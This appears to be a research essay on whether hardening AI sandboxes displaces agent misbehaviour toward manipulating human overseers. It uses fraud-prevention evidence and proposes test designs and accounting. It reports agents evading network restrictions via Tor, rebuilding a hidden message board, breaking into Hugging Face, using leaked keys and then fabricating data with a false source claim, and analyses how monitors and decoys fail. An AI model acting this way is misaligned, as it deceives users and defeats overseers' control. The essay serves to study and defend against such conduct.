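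One reason is that few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Only employees who clicked saw the training, so the 1.7 points measure the effect of running such a programme rather than of studying the material. A company deciding whether to rely on training needs to know the programme's effect.

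Small improvements also count for less when an attacker can try repeatedly. The typical message fooled about 10% of recipients. If each of eight messages had an independent 10% chance of fooling a given employee, 57% of employees would click at least once. The actual figure was just over 56%. Cutting the chance per message to 9% would lower the expected share only to 53%.

Doctors trained in AI have done poorly too. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of lessons on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half of them then received advice from ChatGPT that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and these errors still swayed them. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse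 without it.

Payee-name checks are more useful than general advice because they tell a customer whether the name entered for a payment matches the name on the receiving account, which the fraudster can't easily change. The evidence that they reduce fraud overall is weak, and none of the comparisons below has a control group. Britain's largest banks had to introduce the checks by June 2020, but *Has Confirmation of Payee Reduced APP Fraud?* (Cox, 2022) notes that losses from scams that trick people into making payments rose by 40% in 2021. *Confirmation of Payee* (Bish and Nounou, 2024), a trade-press article, associates the checks with a 17% fall in such fraud in 2023, though UK Finance's figures show British losses falling by only about 5% that year. The article also mentions an 81% fall in one category of fraud in the Netherlands.

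The checks mainly help against redirected payments, not against scams in which the victim trusts the payee. A similar check on an AI agent could confirm that a file is going to the stated address, but not that the agent's reason for sending it is true.

### Limiting what one persuaded person can do

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund deceived customers up to £85,000 per claim, with the customer's bank and the receiving bank each paying half. This gives both banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, even if the customer suspects nothing.

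Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that monthly losses over Britain's main instant payment system were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023. That is a saving of £73 million a year, against extra costs to the banks of £44–56 million. UK Finance reported higher losses in 2025, but its figures probably include many investment scams that predate the rule, whereas Frontier counts scams by when they took place.

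The rule covered every bank at once, so there was no control group. Losses fell most at the banks that had previously had the most fraud. Frontier takes this as a sign that the incentive worked, but unusually high figures also tend to fall by chance. Scams that victims had not yet reported could make the fall look too large. But if fraud would otherwise have grown, as Frontier thinks, the true effect would be larger.

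The improvement probably didn't come from customers being more careful, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule. Frontier found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour, such as carelessness encouraged by guaranteed refunds, had affected the amount of fraud. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The rule may itself have displaced some fraud to payments it doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

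Banks and companies also use payment delays, call-back checks and two-person approval, but there seem to be no comparable evaluations of how much fraud they prevent. The case for these measures rests mostly on reasoning about how they work.

In a call-back check, an employee who receives a payment request phones the supposed sender on a number already on file. Overseers could do something similar with an AI agent by confirming its story with a source it cannot edit. When an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code in July 2026, the maintainer had this kind of outside help from a member of the public, who had warned about the code.

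A delay is more likely to help by giving somebody time to find contradictory evidence than by letting persuasion wear off. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so waiting a day would probably change few minds by itself.

With two-person approval, a model has to mislead two people instead of one. If each has a 30% chance of believing a false story, and they judge independently, both will believe it 9% of the time. But two reviewers who read the same misleading summary don't judge independently. If the correlation between their decisions is 0.5, both will believe it 19.5% of the time. Two reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study would let through about 75% of the dangerous commands, even if they decided independently.

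Limits on authority don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. Suppose a model makes 100 deceptive requests, 10 succeed, and each success exposes 1,000 customer records, or 10,000 in total. Training as effective as the hospital's would prevent about one success, leaving about 9,000 records exposed. A rule that no single approval can release more than 500 records would cut the total to 5,000, even if reviewers were no harder to fool. The model could make up the difference by asking twice as often, but each extra request would give somebody another chance to notice the deception.

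Measures of this kind have the better record so far. British scam losses fell by about a fifth, while training reduced phishing failures by a tenth. This comparison is rough, because the two figures measure different things and only the training figure comes from a randomised trial. The hospital trial gives good reason to expect little from training, but the evidence that the alternatives work is weaker.

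### When checks become routine

One objection to extra checks is that they slow everyone down and soon become automatic, and the evidence supports this for frequent prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Adding prompts could therefore reduce checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust.

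Asking reviewers for approval less often would help, but probably not enough, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The content of the prompts also needs to change. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line. People seem to engage more with proposals they can understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans over taste rather than safety. Longer explanations from the agent may not help, since citations made physicians more likely to accept the wrong answer.

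Automatic screening avoids much of the delay, and in Anthropic's tests its success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But people are still involved. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission, and after repeated blocks the program returns to manual approvals. An honest agent should behave this way, but it also means that a blocked agent may try a person next.

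The burden of extra checks depends on how many decisions they cover. Requiring a second signature on every command would bring a software team to a halt, but the team might need one for releasing customer data only a few times a month. When British banks applied stronger controls to a very large number of payments, Frontier Economics found more friction in some cases but little evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses.

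Organisations can also measure whether a check has become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit an agent's proposals. It also recommends inserting some faulty proposals, with the actions blocked so that a mistaken approval does no damage. If reviewers approve most of these, the agent is in practice acting with less supervision than the organisation's policy specifies.

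## What does partial displacement imply for the design of AI safeguards?

If displacement is usually partial, developers should keep strengthening technical safeguards but expect some blocked attempts to shift elsewhere, including to human overseers. In practice, this mostly means limiting what one person can approve before closing technical routes, giving blocked agents a permitted way to stop, and tracking attempts to manipulate people as well as attempts to get around technical controls. The case for stronger technical safeguards is weakest where a single successful deception could be catastrophic and failed attempts would go unnoticed.

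### Preparing for the next route

It would rarely make sense to leave a known flaw in a sandbox so that a misaligned model has no reason to manipulate staff. Outside hackers could use the same flaw, and a model that escapes through it may do as much harm as one that persuades staff to release it. Evidence from human crime also gives little support for leaving the flaw open, since car immobilisers seem to have prevented far more thefts than they displaced. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites British steering locks as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains, and even those locks seem to have reduced joyriding in the long run. After its July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

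The Center advises police to look for likely displacement before choosing a measure, so that they can prepare to detect it and perhaps block the most attractive alternative in advance. It suggests asking, among other things, how much offenders depend on the crime, whether they have the skills to commit another, and whether they could get the same reward legally. A developer could similarly ask what an agent could no longer achieve after the change, whom it could still contact, and what that person could release.

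Once a sandbox has been repaired, a model trying to get a file out will often find that its next-best option is to manipulate whoever can approve the transfer. The developer should therefore limit that person's authority before repairing the sandbox, or at the same time. If the repair comes in January and the limit in April, for three months the model has a stronger reason to deceive someone who can still release everything. The developer shouldn't delay repairing a dangerous flaw until a new approval system is ready, but can temporarily require two people to sign off on transfers, starting the same day as the repair.

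Limiting one overseer's authority also makes a target of whoever can raise the limit. If an engineer can release up to 500 customer records but an administrator can change that number in a settings menu, the model has a reason to manipulate the administrator. Advice to open-source projects, quoted by Cyber Daily after the AISI incident, applies to both the engineer and the administrator. It recommends independent review, narrow permissions, and alerts whenever someone's role or access changes.

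### Making it worthwhile to stop

In the earlier model, giving up was worth zero, so a blocked offender switched to any route worth more than that. A sanctioned exit, meaning an approved way to stop, can raise the value of giving up. Suppose that finishing a task honestly earns an agent 60 points in training, deceiving its overseer is worth 8 after allowing for the risk of failure, and admitting that the task is impossible earns nothing. An agent that cannot finish does best by deceiving. If an honest report of failure earned 20 points, the agent would do better to report the failure.

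Such a reward can also discourage honest attempts. An agent with a 25% chance of finishing a difficult task honestly can expect 15 points from trying, so it would also do better to stop. In this example the developer could offer 10 points instead, which is still more than deception is worth but less than an honest attempt is worth. Real rewards are harder to set because the developer doesn't know what deception is worth to the agent.

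Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a case from May 2026 in which an exit might have helped. An internal OpenAI model, asked for county earnings data, couldn't get it in the normal way. It searched for leaked access keys and used one, but still failed to get the data. It then supplied nine values and falsely claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website. The model shifted from technical methods to deceiving the user, but no one had strengthened a safeguard, and it might have invented the figures even if it hadn't tried the keys. Lemieux and Abouzeid think it would have been easiest to intervene when normal retrieval failed. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping safely at that point.

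Exits may matter more as models improve, because Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. However, the newest Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment never cheated.

The exit should also be separate from requests for more access. If an agent reports an impossible task to an engineer who can respond by widening its permissions, the agent has another opportunity to mislead someone. A report that can end the task but cannot change the agent's permissions avoids this problem. Even a well-designed exit offers little to a model with a lasting aim of its own, so it can't replace the limits on what an overseer can release.

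### Blocking several methods at once

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing compares changes of method to bacterial mutations, which can make a narrowly targeted drug less effective. A broad-spectrum treatment works against many strains, much as the post office barriers also defeated most sledgehammer attacks.

A narrow block on an AI agent can fail within minutes. In another case that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, the web security company Cloudflare blocked an agent's download from an Australian government agency, and the agent got the same public file from one of the agency's pre-production servers. Unlike a list of forbidden connections, a list of permitted ones also blocks routes that its author didn't think of.

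AISI and OpenAI have both moved toward broader restrictions. Open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time of the incident, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. Even broad restrictions like these need adversarial testing. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environments, the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

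However, an offline environment is broad only against technical methods. If it blocks nearly all of them, manipulating people may be the only route left. A daily limit on how much data can leave the environment is broader, because it restricts a model equally whether the model exploits a flaw or deceives an engineer. Permissions that expire after an hour work similarly. If two measures are about equally good at stopping technical attacks, the developer should choose the one that also limits what a successful deception can achieve.

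### Deflection

Deflection means steering offenders toward less harmful options when the authorities can't stop them altogether. A town might set aside a wall for graffiti, for example, so that fewer people paint trains. The idea follows from the distinction between malign and benign displacement, because authorities who can't prevent all displacement can still try to make it benign.

Designers can deflect an AI agent by giving it a safer source of something it legitimately needs. AISI had given agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, and a local store of approved tools would have met that need without letting them contact strangers. But OpenAI's agents had a similar store, and they turned it into a message board and reached the internet through a flaw in it. A safer source therefore needs its own safeguards, or agents may use it to get around the existing ones.

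A developer could also use a decoy, such as a password that opens nothing and alerts the security team when anyone tries it. In the earlier example, 40 blocked offenders turned to deceiving people because that route was worth 8 to them. If a decoy had seemed worth 15, all 40 would have tried it instead, deceiving nobody and alerting the security team each time.

Decoys work only while the model believes they are real, and some recent models often suspect that their surroundings are artificial. A model that recognises a decoy also learns something about what the security team is watching. An agent that tries a false password may be trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursuing an aim of its own, so the security team should investigate the alert before judging the model.

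### How to count displacement in a test

To measure displacement, researchers would strengthen the technical safeguard in one group and keep the old one throughout in a comparison group. Both groups would have the same model, tasks, overseer, number of required approvals and ways of contacting people. Researchers would record technical attempts and attempts at manipulation in both groups, including failed ones.

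*The Troy Moment* (2026) is a precedent for part of this design. It gave AI agents seven software repairs from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that the agents were not supposed to change. In one condition the agents could edit files easily, while in the other they had to write out each change in a formal format. They could still edit the test in both conditions, so the experiment varied the effort needed to break the rule. The researchers detected violations from the agents' recorded actions and the state of the protected files, rather than from what the agents said. A displacement test would need the same kind of record to check what an agent tells its overseer, but it would also need an overseer the agent could deceive.

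In the invented results below, each figure is the number of attempts per 1,000 runs.

| Group and type of attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened, technical | 40 | 10 |
| Hardened, manipulation | 5 | 11 |
| Comparison, technical | 40 | 40 |
| Comparison, manipulation | 5 | 5 |

Hardening prevented 30 technical attempts and added 6 attempts at manipulation. Displacement is therefore

(11 − 5) ÷ (40 − 10) = 6 ÷ 30 = 20%,

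which corresponds to a weighted displacement quotient of −0.2. The total number of attempts in the hardened group fell from 45 to 21.

The comparison group matters because other things can change between the two periods. If an update to the simulated overseer had raised manipulation in the comparison group from 5 to 8 attempts, hardening would explain only 3 of the 6 extra attempts, and displacement would be 10%.

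Agents in the two groups must not be able to communicate. In the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If an agent in the hardened group left a note on how to mislead the overseer and agents in the comparison group read it, manipulation would rise in both groups and the test would understate displacement.

A thousand runs per group would be too few to measure displacement precisely. Even if the comparison group is perfectly steady and the fall in technical attempts is exact, chance alone would give the 6 extra attempts a 95% interval of about −2 to 14, so displacement could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost half. With 10,000 runs per group and the same rates, the interval for displacement would narrow to about 12% to 28%. Researchers would need roughly 3,500 runs with each safeguard for an 80% chance of detecting a rise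 from 5 to 11 attempts per thousand, and more if copies of the model tend to behave alike.

Researchers should decide in advance what counts as one attempt, because an agent might send ten messages in support of a single lie. Runs must be long enough for a blocked agent to try something else, and equally long in both groups. If a technical attack fails only near the end of a run, the agent may have no time left to approach the overseer.

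The next step is to weight the attempts by harm. If a technical attempt does one unit of harm on average, the total harm in the hardened group depends on how much more harmful a manipulation attempt is.

| Harm per attempt at manipulation | Total before | Total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 21 | −53% |
| 2 | 50 | 32 | −36% |
| 5 | 65 | 65 | 0% |
| 10 | 90 | 120 | +33% |

If 20% of the technical attempts that hardening deters become manipulation attempts, hardening increases total harm once a manipulation attempt does more than five times as much harm as a technical one. The threshold is higher if hardening also makes the remaining technical attempts less likely to succeed.

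### When one success is too many

The main objection to relying on displacement research is that it averages over many small crimes. A city that prevents a thousand car thefts but causes 170 burglaries has probably done well. An AI developer may worry mainly about one event, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. If the displaced attempts are more likely to cause that event than the ones prevented, a large fall in the number of attempts may not reduce the risk much.

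Average harm can fall even while the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose that a manipulation attempt does twice as much ordinary harm as a technical attempt but is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe (10 in a million rather than 1 in a million). In the example, ordinary harm falls by 36%, but the chance of a catastrophe per 1,000 runs rises from 90 to 120 in a million. A security team that tracked only ordinary incidents would think the safeguard was working well.

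Defenders of hardening can reply that it also helps with detection. In July, AISI's agent met network restrictions on GitHub, the site where developers share code, and got around some of them by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The restrictions didn't stop the agent, but they pushed it toward a more conspicuous method, and the unusual traffic set off the alert. Deceiving a person is also risky for a model, because someone who sees through the lie can report it.

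A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that monitors catch 1% of technical attempts and that the developer shuts the model down at the first report of any kind. If the runs continue until there is either a catastrophe or a report, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

c ÷ (c + r),

where c is the expected number of catastrophes per 1,000 runs and r is the expected number of reports. The result depends on how many of the attempts at manipulation people report.

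| Attempts at manipulation reported | Chance of catastrophe first, before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 in a million | 52 in a million |
| 2% | 180 in a million | 375 in a million |

If people report 20% of manipulation attempts, hardening the safeguards makes a catastrophe less likely because the developer finds out sooner, even though each manipulation attempt is ten times as dangerous as the attempt it replaces. If people report only 2%, hardening roughly doubles the risk, because they catch hardly more than the 1% that monitors catch on the original route.

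A report helps only if somebody acts on it. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company didn't respond adequately, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI now requires staff to pause any suspicious activity they can't clear within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security more than a day before the break-in.

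Hardening can also give overseers time to respond, though perhaps not much. After OpenAI deleted its agents' message board in early July, the agents re-created it within four days. That would be enough time to warn staff and suspend the riskiest permissions, but only if the company expected the agents to try again.

Detection may also become less reliable if models keep getting harder to monitor, the trend Taylor and colleagues reported. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer's incidents but haven't improved as quickly at detecting a loss of control. If Verma is right, the companies are adding barriers that could cause displacement faster than they are improving their ability to notice it.

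The objection is therefore strongest where one approval can release something irreversible and failed deceptions usually go unnoticed, and weaker where people report a good share of the attempts and the company stops to investigate. But even where the objection holds, it is mainly a reason to limit the overseer's authority first. Suppose a limit on approvals cuts the chance of catastrophe per attempt at manipulation from 10 in a million to 4. Without any hardening, the limit lowers the risk per 1,000 runs from 90 to 60 in a million. Adding hardening lowers it to 54. Once the limit is in place, hardening reduces the risk instead of increasing it, although most of the reduction comes from the limit.

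Some developers can't impose such a limit, because someone must have the authority to release a new model or shut down a whole system. They might reasonably postpone a technical restriction while they improve the checks on that person, provided the technical route it would close is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. If that route could lead to one, they would be accepting one catastrophic risk to avoid another, and should consider not running the agent until they have dealt with both.

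### Displacement accounting

Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "displacement accounting after every countermeasure" because displacement is predictable. They mention it only in a clause, within a longer list of remedies drawn from situational crime prevention. At minimum, a developer that reports a fall in one kind of misconduct would also have to report how the likely alternatives changed over the same period. A fuller version would include the developer's prediction of the model's next-best route, written before the countermeasure was introduced, and an estimate of the harm from each kind of attempt.

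One result they cite shows why this would help. OpenAI found that its agents' misconduct fell a hundredfold when they ran under the safeguards it uses for its products. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that OpenAI applied these safeguards together, so the result doesn't show which of them worked. A large fall in one kind of misconduct also doesn't show whether the agents became more likely to mislead the people supervising them.

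A company that changes its safeguards every week can't afford to run thousands of tests for each change. It could instead run a fixed set of tests at regular intervals and save the full comparison for changes that close an entire route, such as removing internet access. Small changes can add up, so the regular tests should sometimes compare the current safeguards with those of several months earlier, using the same model.

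It also matters who records and labels incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the company operating an agent usually controls the records and decides how incidents are labelled and when they become public. A developer that has just announced a successful safeguard has little reason to look hard for side effects. An outside evaluator with access to the records would be more credible, particularly on borderline cases such as misleading omissions.

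AISI's response to its July incident is an example of what such accounts would need to cover. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had improved its security. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access. New monitoring can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. AISI also decided that test designs should assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, and that staff should check whether each task can be solved in the intended way.

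These changes follow several of the principles above. Restricting internet access blocks many methods at once, monitoring gives staff a chance to intervene before an agent succeeds, and checking that a task is solvable removes one reason for an agent to look for another route. However, the lessons in AISI's incident report don't include giving agents a sanctioned way to stop and report that they can't complete a task. This would help because a solvable task may still be too difficult for the model attempting it.

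If AISI's changes displace misbehaviour, its agents are now most likely to turn to the testing staff, other agents or any outside service that a test still permits. AISI says it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could provide a baseline if the reviewers count technical attempts separately from attempts to manipulate people. Because AISI introduced its changes together, it would also need to rerun some exercises with one change removed at a time to separate their effects. It could do this safely with the simulated exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues built.
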